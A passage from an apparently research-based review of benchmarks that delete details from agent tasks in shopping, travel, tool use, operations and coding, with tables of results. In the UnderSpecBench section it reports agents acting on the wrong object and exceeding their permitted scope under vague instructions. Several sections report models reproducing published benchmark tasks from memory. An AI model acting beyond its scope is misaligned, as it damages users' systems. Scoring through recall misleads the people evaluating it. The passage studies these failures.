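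HiL-Bench records each blocker separately, so researchers can see which ones an agent asked about. But an agent has to resolve all of a task's blockers to pass, so researchers can't tell from the pass rate how much harm each one would do alone.

In tests of agents that manage running software systems, Ji and colleagues separately vary how clearly the user states the aim, how clearly the user identifies the system to act on, and how much the wording reveals about the possible damage. This lets them trace the effects of each kind of vagueness more precisely. They found that agents acted on the wrong system mainly when the user had not clearly identified the right one. Cues about the possible damage had little effect.

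For software issues, the closest equivalent is Kim and colleagues' method, which removes labelled parts of an issue in steps and tests further combinations. The number of possible combinations grows quickly. An issue with five removable details has 32 possible versions, so testing them all for 500 such issues would take 16,000 runs per model, even with one attempt at each.

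## How are details removed from shopping, travel and tool-use tasks?

An agent repairing software often learns from an error message or a failing command that it lacks something, but an agent shopping online rarely gets such a warning. If a shopper forgets to mention that the sandals should be blue, the agent can still search, choose a pair, pay for them and report success. The colour is a *preference*, a detail that limits which results are acceptable but isn't needed to produce a result. Deleting it means that more products match the written request, although the shopper still wants the same few.

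Suppose 40 products fit a shortened request, and five of them also have the size and colour that the researchers deleted. An agent that picks one of the 40 at random gives the shopper the right product with probability

$$\frac{5}{40} = 12.5\%.$$

With the full request, the agent would choose among the five and always succeed, so the deletion lowers its success rate by 87.5 percentage points. The loss depends on the shop's stock as much as on the deleted words. If 35 of the 40 products had the right size and colour, a blind choice would succeed 87.5% of the time, and the same deletion would lower the success rate by only 12.5 points.

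WebShop, the simulated shop used in the experiments below, also gives a higher reward the closer the chosen product is to the target, but a purchase counts as a success only if it earns the full reward. The real formula is more complicated, but a simplified example has four equally weighted requirements. The request still mentions a non-slip sole and a price limit, but the size and colour have been removed.

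| Products that fit the shortened request | Requirements met | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 5 with the right size and colour | 4 of 4 | 100 |
| 15 with only one of the two right | 3 of 4 | 75 |
| 20 with both wrong | 2 of 4 | 50 |

A blind choice now scores 65.6 points on average but still gets the right product only 12.5% of the time, so the average understates the effect of the deletion.

### Shopping with most of the request missing

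ChatShop shortens WebShop requests to about two words but keeps the type of product and the price limit. Chen and colleagues built it because they found that the full requests turned shopping into a matching exercise. When they pasted a full request into WebShop's own search engine, the first 50 results included a product worth full marks 86.8% of the time. A small ranking model then chose such a product in 78.3% of cases, compared with 59.6% for human experts, but the model had an easier task because it didn't have to select options such as size. Since even experts often failed with full requests, the baseline for these experiments is well below 100%.

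They then ran three models from 2023 on the full and shortened requests. In two of the settings, the agent could ask a simulated shopper up to five questions.

| Average reward | CodeLlama 32B | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full request | 64.5 | 76.0 | 80.1 |
| Shortened request, no questions | 34.3 | 43.4 | 48.8 |
| Shortened request, agent decides whether to ask | no result | 40.6 | 49.7 |
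| Shortened request, agent must alternate questions and searches | 28.9 | 68.2 | 68.1 |

The deletions lowered each model's score by 30 to 33 points. When GPT-4 could decide for itself whether to ask, it recovered only one point, because it tended to choose a product after little or no conversation. In the last row, the software forced the agents to ask questions and summarise what they knew before each step. GPT-3.5 then recovered 76% of its loss and GPT-4 recovered 62%. CodeLlama scored lower than it had without questions, so asking helps only a model that can use the answers.

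The kind of question also mattered. When GPT-3.5 showed the shopper a product and asked how it compared with the one they wanted, its best result was 51.6, compared with 68.2 when it asked ordinary questions. Some of the remaining loss had little to do with missing information, because agents often misunderstood an answer or lost track of a requirement the shopper had already given.

ChatShop shortens every request, so an agent that always asks looks sensible. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (Matsnev, 2026) shortens only half of a set of WebShop requests. It removes attribute words such as "black" or "leather" and clauses that specify an option, but keeps the product type and the price limit. The shop still stocks suitable products. An agent can ask for clarification at any point, and if its request was shortened, it receives the complete original.

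Matsnev tested whether agents could tell the two halves apart. At every step, each model separately scored its confidence in its next action and how incomplete the request seemed. If the incompleteness score reached 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, the model had to ask. The last column below is calculated from his published precision, recall and accuracy.

| Model | Asked about shortened requests | Asked about full requests |
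|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | 83% | 39% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 70% | 58% |
| Qwen3.5 35B | 51% | 51% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 26% | 84% |
| GPT-5.1 | 11% | 26% |

Only GLM-4.7 clearly distinguished the shortened requests from the full ones. GPT-5.1 and GPT-OSS asked more often when nothing was missing. So did DeepSeek under a simpler prompt that covered only confidence in the next action. It asked questions about 10% of the shortened requests and 62% of the full ones. This is probably because detailed requests are hard to satisfy. An agent that can't find black leather boots in size 9 under $60 asks about the problem, whereas one looking for any boots under $60 finds some at once. If so, the agents were asking when a task seemed hard, and deleting preferences had made it seem easier.

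These percentages come from about 80 to 100 scored runs per model. The published success rates combine both halves of the mixed set, so they don't show how much the deletions lowered success. Depending on the prompt, GPT-5.1 succeeded on 14% to 25% of tasks in the mixed set, compared with 26% to 42% of ordinary WebShop tasks. Asking it to score the request as well also lowered its success rate on ordinary WebShop tasks, where Matsnev had deleted nothing, from 31.9% with the simpler prompt to 26.1%.

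Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Less, Ask Better*, withheld the price limit too. Each request in their Ambiguous WebShop consists of "Find me" and a short search phrase, such as "milks & creams", while a simulated shopper holds back an average of 7.1 requirements. A program deleted the details. It rejected 19 candidates whose opening phrase revealed a withheld attribute or option, and it checked that the opening and the private requirements together reproduced the original request exactly.

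Eight models, including GPT-6 Astra and Grok 4.6, tried 160 of these requests. Their average reward was 16.4 points higher when they could ask unlimited questions than when they couldn't ask any. No setting gave an agent the complete request at the start, so this gain can't be expressed as a share of the reward lost by removing details, as it can for ChatShop. Much of that loss probably remained, because the agents asked an average of 1.28 questions and obtained only 31.1% of the withheld requirements, or about two out of seven. The models differed widely. Allowing a single question raised Grok 4.6's reward by 34.4 points, while Llama 4 Maverick asked a question in fewer than a quarter of its sessions even without a limit.

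A further experiment shows that an agent can easily mistake a list of options for a preference. A second call to the same model reviewed each question before the agent asked it, and was meant to block any whose answer the agent already had or could look up. On the shopping tasks, 94.7% of the blocked questions were about requirements that the shopper was still withholding. For instance, the reviewer might see that the shop stocked several waist sizes and treat the question as answered, although the list didn't show which size the shopper wore. The team then made the reviewer justify each block by citing the shopper's earlier answer, naming a tool that returned the answer, or explaining why no answer would change the purchase. The average reward of three GPT models rose from 40.0 to 45.2.

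### A trip without a date or a budget

Travel requests contain both preferences, such as a liking for Italian food, and basic facts that an agent needs before it can plan anything. Full requests usually come from *TravelPlanner* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark built from 1,225 requests for trips of three, five or seven days. The agent searches a fixed database of flights, hotels, restaurants and attractions, then writes a day-by-day plan, which a program checks against two kinds of rule.

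| Rules | What the program checks |
|---|---|
| Hard constraints, which the user states | total budget; house rules, such as whether pets may stay; type of room; cuisine; no flights or no driving |
| Commonsense constraints, which nobody states | only places in the database; nothing essential missing, such as a hotel; each day's activities in that day's city; a sensible route; no repeated restaurants; no repeated attractions; no clashing means of transport; minimum stays at hotels |

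A plan passes only if it meets every rule that applies. This was very hard for the models of the time, and GPT-4 passed on 0.6% of requests.

Even these full requests leave much unsaid, because the user expects the agent to know commonsense rules such as not eating in the same restaurant every night. Researchers can't delete these rules because they were never in the text. The budget is a more promising detail to delete. Graduate students wrote a working plan for every request, and Xie and colleagues then reset each budget using the cost of that plan, because a generous budget would have allowed too many plans. An agent that never sees the budget therefore has little margin for error.

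Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Ask-before-Plan*, made incomplete versions of these requests by removing the place of departure, the destination, the departure date, the length of the trip, the number of travellers or the budget. Only the budget is one of TravelPlanner's hard constraints. The other five are basic details of the trip, and leaving one out is more disruptive than leaving out a food preference. An agent can still pick a restaurant without knowing what food the travellers like, but it can't look up a flight without knowing where it leaves from.

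The test set has 1,000 requests. A tenth have no defect, and the rest are split evenly between one, two and three defects. For about a third of the 1,800 defects, the team changed a detail instead of deleting it, so that nothing in the database could match it. For example, a request might specify a type of accommodation that the destination doesn't offer. The team also set an order for the questions because the defects depend on one another, and it makes little sense to discuss hotels before settling the destination.

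To measure the effect, GPT-3.5 planned the trips with and without the user's answers to a separate questioning agent.

| Result | With answers | Without answers |
|---|---|---|
| Agent delivered a plan | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Commonsense rules met | 64.3% | 53.3% |
| Hard constraints met | 19.2% | 8.4% |
| Plans that met every rule | 0.1% | 0% |

The answers more than doubled the share of hard constraints met, but they led to only one fully correct plan in 1,000. The strictest measure therefore can't show whether the missing details mattered, because the planner would usually have failed even with the answers. No more than 8% of its plans with the answers stayed within budget at any of the three difficulty levels.

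On the easiest requests, plans broke one rule more often when the planner had the answers. Only 6.0% respected hotels' minimum stays, compared with 31.6% without the answers. Zhang, Deng and colleagues suggest that the longer conversation distracted the planner. Another possibility is that plans made without the answers, which more often lacked essential parts, named fewer hotels and so had fewer minimum stays to break.

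The questioning agent is a small Llama model trained on examples from the same collection. With accurate search results, it correctly judged whether a question was needed in 99.4% of cases. GPT-3.5 scored 47.0% without such training. The trained model's training examples repeated the same few kinds of defect, so its score is weak evidence that it would detect an unfamiliar omission.

Evidence on deleted travel details is limited, and newer benchmarks have added little to it. In *Trip+*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) test 18 recent models on 153 conversations about travel in 40 Chinese cities. At each turn, the agent has to produce a plan, ask for clarification or explain that no plan can work. The team wrote these conversations from scratch, first specifying what the user needed and which response was correct, then having those facts turned into a message. The benchmark therefore has a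 reliable record of the right response, but no full version of each vague request to compare it with. Scoring for a turn ends once the agent correctly asks for clarification, so the benchmark doesn't measure how much the missing detail would have harmed the plan.

UserBench (2025) also lets agents question a simulated user who knows a limited set of facts. Chen, Trivedi and colleagues (2026) object in *AppWorld-UL* that UserBench has a small environment and covers few kinds of interaction. The best comparison of travel planning with and without deleted details therefore still comes from GPT-3.5.

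### Values that a tool can't run without

Agents act through *tool calls*, which are instructions to software, such as a request to send money or cancel an order. Many calls have *required arguments*, which are values the software needs before it can run. For example, a payment needs a recipient and an amount, but colour is usually an optional filter in a shop's search function.

If a user writes "pay Anna back" and neither the message nor the agent's apps reveal the amount, the agent can't work out the correct call, but it can still make an incorrect one. The payment service will reject an empty amount but accept either $20 or $50, because it can check that a value is present but not whether the user meant it. A guess is also less likely to be close enough than in a shopping task. A shopper may tolerate sandals in the wrong shade of blue, but a grader will usually give no credit for sending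 money to the wrong person.

A missing argument may be easier to notice, however, because the call has an obvious blank to fill. Matsnev's second set of tasks offers some support for this. He took instructions from ALFWorld, a text simulation of a household, and removed either the object or the place from tasks such as putting a mug on a desk. With the same prompt as in the shopping test, GPT-5.1 asked for clarification on about 48% of the shortened tasks and about 3% of the full ones. GPT-OSS, which had asked mostly about the wrong shopping requests, asked on about 73% of the shortened tasks and 30% of the full ones. The wording probably helped too, because the shortened instructions mark the gap with words such as "something" and "somewhere", while a request for boots under $60 seems complete.

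*AppWorld-UL* tests missing arguments in a larger setting, with nine simulated apps modelled on services such as Amazon and Spotify, and more than 475 functions that an agent can call. Chen, Trivedi and colleagues describe each task by four parts,

$$\mathcal{T} = (I, S_0, \mathcal{E}, \mathcal{K}),$$

where $I$ is the instruction, $S_0$ the starting state of the apps, $\mathcal{E}$ the grader and $\mathcal{K}$ the set of facts that only the user knows. In a full task, $\mathcal{K}$ is empty. To make a task underspecified, they take a fact out of $I$ and put it into $\mathcal{K}$. For example, an instruction to return the Nike shirt bought on 15 January becomes "return the shirt I bought last week".

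This cut alone might not make the request ambiguous, because a user who bought only one shirt that week has still identified it. The team therefore makes sure that the order history contains several shirts from that week. A guess is right half the time if there are two shirts, but almost certain to be wrong if the user hasn't said which of several dozen flights to book.

Editing the order history as well as the text means that the original task and its variant run in different environments, so they are not a strict matched pair. An agent might do worse on the variant just because it has to sort through more shirts. Chen, Trivedi and colleagues provide a better comparison by also running GPT-5.5 in the altered apps with all the user's facts supplied in advance. It completed 78.1% of the tasks this way and 41.8% when it had to obtain the facts itself. Among models that were not given the facts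 in advance, Claude Opus 4.7 did best, at 48.6%.

GPT-5.5's 36-point gap is not due only to deleted details. In some of the 516 tasks, the user asks for something impossible, such as a size that has sold out, and the agent has to say so and get a new instruction. In others, the agent has to ask for approval before an expensive step. Two or three of these situations occur together in 210 tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 completed 35.7% of those, which implies that it completed about 57% of the others.

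### One question goes further in a shop

Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues also tested their eight models on simulated customer service for a retailer, an airline and a telephone company. These tasks come from τ-bench and its successor, in which the agent has to change orders, bookings or accounts through tool calls. The customer opens with a general aim and gives details only when asked. Customers in the original benchmarks already revealed facts in stages, so there was no complete opening request to cut down, and the team rewrote the customer's instructions instead.

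The table compares what agents gained by asking freely with the share of that gain they kept under a limit on questions.

| Tasks | Gain from asking freely | Kept with one question | Kept with three questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 16.4 points | 93% | 96% |
| Retail service | 21.5 points | 35% | 76% |
| Telephone service | 7.6 points | 34% | 76% |
| Airline service | 10.5 points | 20% | 65% |

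One question was nearly enough for shopping but far from enough for customer service. This fits the difference between preferences and tool-call arguments. A shopper's answer about size raises the reward even if the colour is still unknown, but an agent that knows which booking to change can't finish the job without the new date. The team's explanation is that one message can ask about several shopping requirements together. The limit also restricted customer service agents more, since agents that could ask freely asked between 2.6 and 3.8 questions per task there, compared with 1.28 in shopping. The airline figure for a single question is especially uncertain because its margin of error includes zero.

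### When the missing argument is the target

In operations work, the most important argument is often the name of the target, such as a code branch to delete or a server to restart. Ji and colleagues built UnderSpecBench around such commands, swapping phrases in full instructions to make vaguer ones. The aim and the target each have four levels of clarity, and the cue about possible damage has two, so the 69 task families yield 2,208 instructions.

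At the clearest level, the instruction gives the target's full and unique name. At the vaguest, it may refer only to "the old one" when several objects fit. The permitted scope of the action, which the grader uses to judge whether the agent went too far, is the same at every level. The table shows the results for five combinations of model and agent software as outcomes per 100 instructions. One action can count in both of the last two rows.

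| Outcome per 100 instructions | Target fully named | Target at its vaguest |
|---|---|---|
| Agent acted | 71 | 60 |
| Did the right thing and nothing more | 48 | 5 |
| Acted on the wrong object | 7 | 45 |
| Exceeded the permitted scope | 22 | 52 |

As the target became vaguer, the agents became only slightly more hesitant, and most of their actions were wrong. Agents often exceeded the permitted scope even when the target was fully named, partly because some of those instructions had a vague aim. The figures are weighted towards DeepSeek V4, which contributed the most runs, acted on 83% of its instructions and asked about fewer than 2%.

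Agents handled a vague aim better than a vague target. Among the runs where an agent acted, the share that did the right thing and nothing more fell from 51% to 29% as the aim became less clear, and from 68% to 9% as the target became less clear. An agent that knows exactly which branch the user means can often infer that the user wants it deleted, but knowing only that the user wants something deleted helps much less in choosing the branch.

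The agents asked questions more often each time the target became vaguer, probably because they could see the candidates and had an obvious question to ask. Vaguer aims had a less consistent effect. For Claude Haiku 4.5 in Claude Code, the rate of asking rose to 63% at the third level, then fell to 50% at the vaguest. The rate also depended on the software running the model. Codex-5.1-mini asked the user in 32% of runs in OpenAI's own Codex program and 11% in OpenCode, where it more often stopped after describing what it would do.

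Ji and colleagues report that, among runs in which the agent acted, between 55.8% and 67.8% crossed at least one boundary, by touching the wrong object or exceeding the permitted scope. The range across all runs was lower, between 27% and 46%, because agents often did nothing.

The harm from a wrong guess also depends on what the call controls. Agents exceeded their scope in 16% of runs on software release tasks, where the action usually affects one object, compared with 60% on deployment and network traffic tasks and 77% on infrastructure and monitoring tasks. In the last two groups, a setting that looks local may affect a whole system, so an agent can find the right object and still change far more than the user intended.

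## Can the agent still work out what was deleted?

Some deleted details are *recoverable*, meaning the agent can still work them out without asking anyone. It may use other words in the request, the environment, convention, or its memory of the published task.

In the payroll variant, the agent can work out the deleted detail from the remaining words because, given attendance and pay rates, there is little else to put in a column headed Total Earnings.

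The agent can recover the name of the attendance file by listing the folder. Software agents can also run the faulty program. For the shortened byte-input issue from Vijayvargiya and colleagues, an agent can try the likely methods on bytes and see which one produces an error. *Clarify the User or Verify the World?* (2026) examines 19,022 events in τ-bench, the customer service simulation, and finds that 89.1% of the missing information was in the environment and the user had the other 10.9%. These figures count what agents needed at each step of a conversation, so they don't measure what share of deliberately deleted details agents can recover.

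An agent can also fill a gap by following a convention. Under a common Unix rule, the two-digit years 69 to 99 mean 1969 to 1999, and 00 to 68 mean 2000 to 2068. A programmer who isn't told how to read "75" can use that rule, and will be wrong only if the user wanted a different one.

A model that has memorized a task can reproduce its details from very little information. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a test in which Gemini 3 Flash, given only a software task's identifier, reproduced details of the issue and the fix, including a new pattern for checking usernames.

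### Why recovery distorts the scores

An agent that completes the payroll correctly without asking has acted sensibly, but a researcher who counts only whether it asked the expected question will record a failure. Vijayvargiya and colleagues' detection test has this problem. It counts an agent as having missed the omission if the agent asks nothing in its first three turns, even if it later finds the failing method in the code and repairs it. Pu and colleagues try to avoid this when they analyse agents' questions. Their judging model marks it as a fault if an agent asks about something it could have inferred or found.

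Recall usually causes the opposite error, making an agent seem better at handling vague requests than it is. An agent that remembers the published fix scores as well as one that investigated carefully, but it would have no fix to remember for a new request from a real user.

### Running agents on the variants

Pu and colleagues check their guessability predictions by running an agent three times on each variant. Each run ends in a *terminal state*, the list of checkpoints the agent passed and failed. The variant's label depends on $c$, the number of successful runs, and $k$, the number of different terminal states.

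| Label | Rule | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome-critical | $c = 0$ | no run succeeded |
| Divergent | $c > 0$ and $k > 1$ | at least one run succeeded, but the runs ended differently |
| Benign | $c > 0$ and $k = 1$ | the agent reliably succeeded |

A separate check removes variants that have become a different task. The rules fit MCP-Atlas less well, because a run there needs to pass only 75% of the checkpoints to succeed. Three runs could all succeed and still count as divergent because they missed different checkpoints.

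Pu and colleagues then measured pass@3 for several models on the full tasks and on the variants, with and without questions. These are the averages across models:

| Source of the tasks | Full task | Variant, no questions | Variant, questions allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas | 96% | 44% | 73% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 91% | 73% | 79% |
| TheAgentCompany | 66% | 30% | 37% |

The 73% for MCP-Atlas would be 72% with the other figure that Pu and colleagues give for Gemini 3 Pro.

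Deletion seems to do much more damage on MCP-Atlas than on SWE-Bench Pro partly because of how the team chose the variants. They selected 50 outcome-critical, 30 divergent and 20 benign variants for MCP-Atlas, and 31, 34 and 35 respectively for SWE-Bench Pro. With the SWE-Bench Pro mix, the MCP-Atlas average would have been about 58% instead of 44%, halving the gap between the two benchmarks.

The results by label are more informative. The averages here are calculated from the scores of the individual models.

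| Variants | Full task | No questions | Questions allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas, outcome-critical | 95% | 10% | 63% |
| MCP-Atlas, divergent | 97% | 65% | 73% |
| MCP-Atlas, benign | 97% | 94% | 94% |
| SWE-Bench Pro, outcome-critical | 83% | 28% | 52% |
| SWE-Bench Pro, divergent | 90% | 90% | 88% |
| SWE-Bench Pro, benign | 96% | 96% | 94% |

Asking questions helped agents mostly on the outcome-critical variants. It did little or nothing for them on the others, where they could usually manage without an answer. The same was true of the tasks from TheAgentCompany, where asking raised success on outcome-critical variants from 7% to 18% and made no difference, on average, on the rest.

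The type of deleted detail also mattered. The next table gives average pass@3 without questions.

| Deleted detail | MCP-Atlas | SWE-Bench Pro | TheAgentCompany |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 43% | 61% | 31% |
| Constraint | 33% | 75% | 43% |
| Input | 40% | 84% | 30% |
| Context | 83% | 81% | no variants |

Removing context from MCP-Atlas tasks barely hurt performance. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash still solved 92% of those variants, and Opus gained nothing from asking for clarification. But the percentages all correspond to whole numbers out of 12, so each variant is worth about eight percentage points. If most of the 12 were labeled benign, the way the team selected variants would explain the high score.

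Huang and colleagues found the opposite in AM-Bench, where agents rarely succeeded without the context. But their "context" includes the choice of data source, which Pu and colleagues would call an input. They also edited the tools' messages, which removed one way for agents to recover the missing context.

Deleting a second detail can remove the clue that would have let the agent work out the first. On MCP-Atlas, the average pass@3 was 50.5% for variants with one missing segment and 39.3% for those with two.

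### How reliable are labels from three runs?

Suppose an agent has probability $p$ of solving a variant in any one run, and the runs are independent. The chance that all three fail is

$$(1-p)^3.$$

If $p$ is 30%, this is 0.7³, or about 34%. About a third of such variants would therefore be labeled outcome-critical, even though the agent can solve them without help 30% of the time. It would take nine runs to bring the chance of this mistake below 5%.

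The labels also depend on the agent that made the runs. On SWE-Bench Pro, GPT-5.2 solved none of the outcome-critical variants and all of the divergent and benign ones. The rules guarantee those scores for the agent whose runs set the labels, so GPT-5.2 was probably that agent. It scored 84% on the divergent tasks with the full statements and 100% with the shortened ones. A variant is labeled divergent only if at least one run succeeds, so pass@3 for those runs has to be 100%. The deletions are unlikely to have made the tasks easier.

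This makes GPT-5.2's gain from asking hard to interpret. Its success on the 31 outcome-critical variants rose from 0% to 71% when it could ask, which accounts for its whole 22-point gain on SWE-Bench Pro. But some of those variants may have been labeled outcome-critical through bad luck. If GPT-5.2 could solve a variant 30% of the time without asking anything, it would have a 66% chance of at least one success in three new runs.

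Among other models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 45% of the same variants without asking questions, Gemini 3 Flash 39% and Gemini 3 Pro 26%. The labels on MCP-Atlas are much more consistent across models, and each of the five models solved only 8% to 14% of the outcome-critical variants there.

Researchers have reused the labels with other models. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) uses 84 LHAW variants and their labels, and adds DeepSeek V3.2 for the MCP-Atlas part. It describes divergent variants as leading to valid but unintended results. Under the original rule, however, every divergent variant has at least one run that gives the intended result.

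Labels like these go out of date as models improve. A stronger agent may find the missing file or notice a clue that earlier agents overlooked, so a variant that was outcome-critical in early 2026 may be benign for a later model. A test that still requires the agent to ask a question would then penalise the better agent. The same could happen if a model memorises the released LHAW data during training, since it includes each variant's original statement and the deleted value. Anyone who reuses the labels for a new model should run the trials again.

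### File locations in the code

An agent may still benefit from being told a detail it could find itself. The simulated user in the Interaction setting of *Ambig-SWE* had the locations of the files the agent needed to change. Vijayvargiya and colleagues call this information redundant because an agent can get it from the code. They compared issues where the agent got the locations from the user with issues where it didn't.

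| Model | Issues where it obtained the locations | Solved without them | Solved with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12% | 61% | 67% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 19% | 55% | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 9% | 38% | 60% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 25% | 25% | 37% |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 31% | 5% | 13% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 30% | 4% | 6% |

Five of the six models did better when they had the locations. Searching uses steps, and a weak agent may never find the right file. The difference was 22 points for Sonnet 3.5 and six for Sonnet 4. Vijayvargiya and colleagues attribute this to newer models being better at finding the relevant code. The comparison is rough because the agents chose when to ask, so the two groups contain different issues. Sonnet 3.5 obtained the locations for fewer than 50 issues.

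Qwen did slightly worse when it was given the file locations. After the user named the files, it often explored the code again until it reached the same files.

### When a model remembers the source task

Qwen also seemed to supply deleted facts from memory. One shortened issue was about how a program interprets two-digit years. Qwen cited internet standards and the Unix rule, decided that the program's cutoff of 70 was wrong, and wrote a fix that proved correct. The agents had no web browser, so Qwen must have learned the standards in training. Vijayvargiya and colleagues think that correct assumptions like this may have inflated Qwen's score on the shortened issues. This one case doesn't show whether Qwen knew the convention or remembered the project's own fix.

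Maths provides more direct evidence that models complete shortened benchmark problems from memory. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cut off the ends of published problems and had models continue the text. One problem is to count the integers *n* greater than 1 for which 2²⁴ is a perfect *n*th power. The answer is 7, because *n* can be any divisor of 24 except 1. Qwen2.5-7B received only the opening words, which ask how many integers *n* greater than 1 meet some condition. It reproduced the rest word for word and answered 7. Llama 3.1 8B made up a different question about divisors.

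The table shows the models' results when given the first 60% of each problem. LiveMathBench is a newer collection, and the version tested dates from May 2025.

| Model and collection | Restored the rest exactly | Gave the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH-500 | 54.6% | 53.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MATH-500 | 3.8% | 2.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, LiveMathBench | 0% | 2.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, LiveMathBench | 0% | 1.0% |

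Qwen's success disappeared on the newer problems, which is strong evidence that it had memorised many of the older ones. Fan and colleagues took their harder missing-premise problems from the same MATH-500 collection. Such recall would raise a model's score in a software task, but it would lower the score in their experiment, because the correct response there is to abstain and a model that remembers the deleted premise may answer instead.

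However, a model can sometimes complete a problem it hasn't memorized. *How Much Is Left Matters* (Anand, 2026) repeated the test with seven models and included problems from the 2026 AIME, which took place after all seven had been released. Given the first 40% or 60% of a problem, no model restored the rest exactly. Given the first 80%, they did so in 6.2% of cases, because often only a short request such as "Find m+n" remained.

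The same effect appeared on MATH-500. By a looser measure based on shared words, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct restored 31.5% of the endings with at most eight words and 5.5% of those with at least 25. Stock phrases explained only 21% of the apparent matches. More often, the beginning of a problem made its ending predictable, for instance when the last words repeated a quantity defined earlier. Most LHAW variants lack only one or two short segments, so an agent that fills such a gap correctly may simply have inferred the missing text from the rest of the statement.

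Anand addresses this by comparing each model with models from other families. If those models also complete a problem, the problem was probably predictable. This comparison cut Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's completion rate on MATH-500 from 22.6% to 11.4%. Researchers could do the same with deleted details, although one family might also recover details that others can't because it reasons better.

A model that fails to complete the text may still have learned from the problem. DeepSeek's R1-Distill-Qwen-7B restored only 2.6% of the endings, although it is derived from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which restored over half. Anand suggests that further training can hide verbatim recall while the model keeps some of the benefit of having seen the problem.

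### Memory of software fixes

Software benchmarks have the same problem, and their fixes are also public. In one OpenAI test, GPT-5.2 received a task's identifier and a hint that a login function shouldn't query the database when the username is missing. Its fix also checked for a missing password, as the real one does, though the hint contained nothing about passwords. OpenAI calls this the exact fix, but GPT-5.2 put the check a few lines too early, so it would reject users whose name reached the function under a different label.

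In another case, the tests for a task require a parameter called edit_only, which isn't explicitly requested even in the full task statement. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that the parameter had appeared around version 4.1 of the software. If an agent can supply a detail that was missing from the full task, it may also be able to supply one that researchers delete.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, tested how common this is. Human experts divided SWE-bench Verified issues into pieces and revealed them one at a time, from general to specific, to models that had no access to the code. Every model produced specific information that wasn't yet in the prompt for more than 65% of the issues, and parts of the fix or the tests for more than 18%. The larger figure is weaker evidence of memorisation because it appears to include cases where the model only named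 an affected file. A model trained on a popular project's code might name the right file even if the issue wasn't in its training data.

Chen and colleagues then renamed, reordered and rewrote parts of the code without changing what it did, and reworded the issues. Success on SWE-bench Verified fell by 6.0 to 14.4 percentage points, but it held steady on issues written after the models' release. The changes therefore don't seem to make repairs harder in general, and success on the older issues probably fell because the material was less familiar. Testing agents on shortened issues in code altered this way would help show how much of their success depends on memory.

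OpenAI found fewer and milder signs of memorisation in SWE-Bench Pro, which supplied 100 of the LHAW variants, and no model reproduced a complete fix. But OpenAI later audited the benchmark and estimated that about 30% of its tasks are broken. Pu and colleagues probably avoided many of these because they kept only tasks that three models had solved, though this filter could also favour tasks that the models remembered.

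### Withholding facts that exist nowhere else

Researchers can avoid most of these problems by inventing the missing facts. Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) did this for 15 office and data tasks in *Ignorance or Incompetence?*. They put private rules in a short document and ran the same agent with and without it, keeping the task instructions identical.

In one task, the agent works out the cost of a product from its parts. The document sets an overhead rate of 12%, which compounds at each level of assembly. A part that costs $100 and passes through two levels therefore comes to

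$$100 \times 1.12^2 = 125.44.$$

An agent without the document might reasonably pick another rate or add the overhead only once. It cannot find out which choice the grader marks as correct.

Claude Opus 4.8 attempted each task five times with the document and five times without it. It succeeded in 51 of 75 runs with the document and in none of the 75 without it. In the 24 runs that failed with the document, the agent had everything it needed, so missing rules can't explain those failures. It failed three of the tasks in all five runs with the document, so its failures on those tasks without the document aren't evidence about the effect of withholding the rules.

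Tian and colleagues also checked that success depended on the content of the document. For the costing task, they wrote a false version of it with an overhead rate of 15% and two other wrong rules. Opus passed all five runs with the correct document and none with the false one. They ran this check on only one task and one model.

A second model, Qwen3.6-Plus, passed only 17 of 75 runs with the document. To find out why, the researchers took the costing task and a smaller version of a contract-review task and put all the material into an ordinary conversation. Qwen had to state the private rules and then apply them, and it did both correctly in all 20 conversations. In the original agent setting, it had failed all five runs on each task. So it could understand the rules and do the calculations, and the trouble was more likely in finding files, using tools or producing the required format.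 Researchers who see a low score with complete information might wrongly blame this kind of failure on a lack of knowledge.

The design doesn't test whether an agent would ask for the rules. The instructions mention an in-house specification and tell the agent to follow common conventions if it can't find one. That fallback guarantees an answer to grade but encourages guessing. Also, only nine of the 15 tasks had automatic checks for leaked rules.

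Some of the documents contain difficult calculation methods as well as private rules. A more capable agent may be able to work out the methods, but Tian and colleagues expect that better reasoning alone won't let it work out an arbitrary overhead rate. An agent could still remember the rate, because five of the tasks are now public, so the team recommends generating new versions with different values. If a new version set the rate at 13% and an agent without the document still used 12%, it would probably be remembering the published task.

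## When does a deletion make the task impossible or turn it into another task?

An agent without Tian and colleagues' costing document can't find out that the overhead rate is 12%, so its failure doesn't show carelessness. An agent can also fail after choosing one of several results that the shortened request allows, or after doing exactly what the request describes. The grader records all three as the same failure, so researchers have to distinguish them themselves.

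Pu and colleagues mention a request to find all users between the ages of 18 and 34. The table shows three ways to remove the ages. The third is theirs, and the first two are invented for comparison.

| Shortened request | Effect of the deletion | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|
| Find all users in the target age group | The task is impossible without asking, because nothing reveals the target ages | Ask for the ages |
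| Find all young adult users | Several results are reasonable, such as users aged 18 to 30 or 18 to 34, but the grader accepts only one | Ask, or choose a range and state it |
| Find all users | The request is complete but describes a new task | List every user |

The effect of a deletion depends on the environment as well as the wording. If the database includes a campaign plan with the target ages, the agent can complete the first request without help. If every user is between 18 and 34, even "all users" gives the right list.

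Researchers who test models on maths problems often make the problems impossible on purpose and reward the model for not answering. In the agent experiments, the grader usually still checks for the original result.

### How LHAW filters out new tasks

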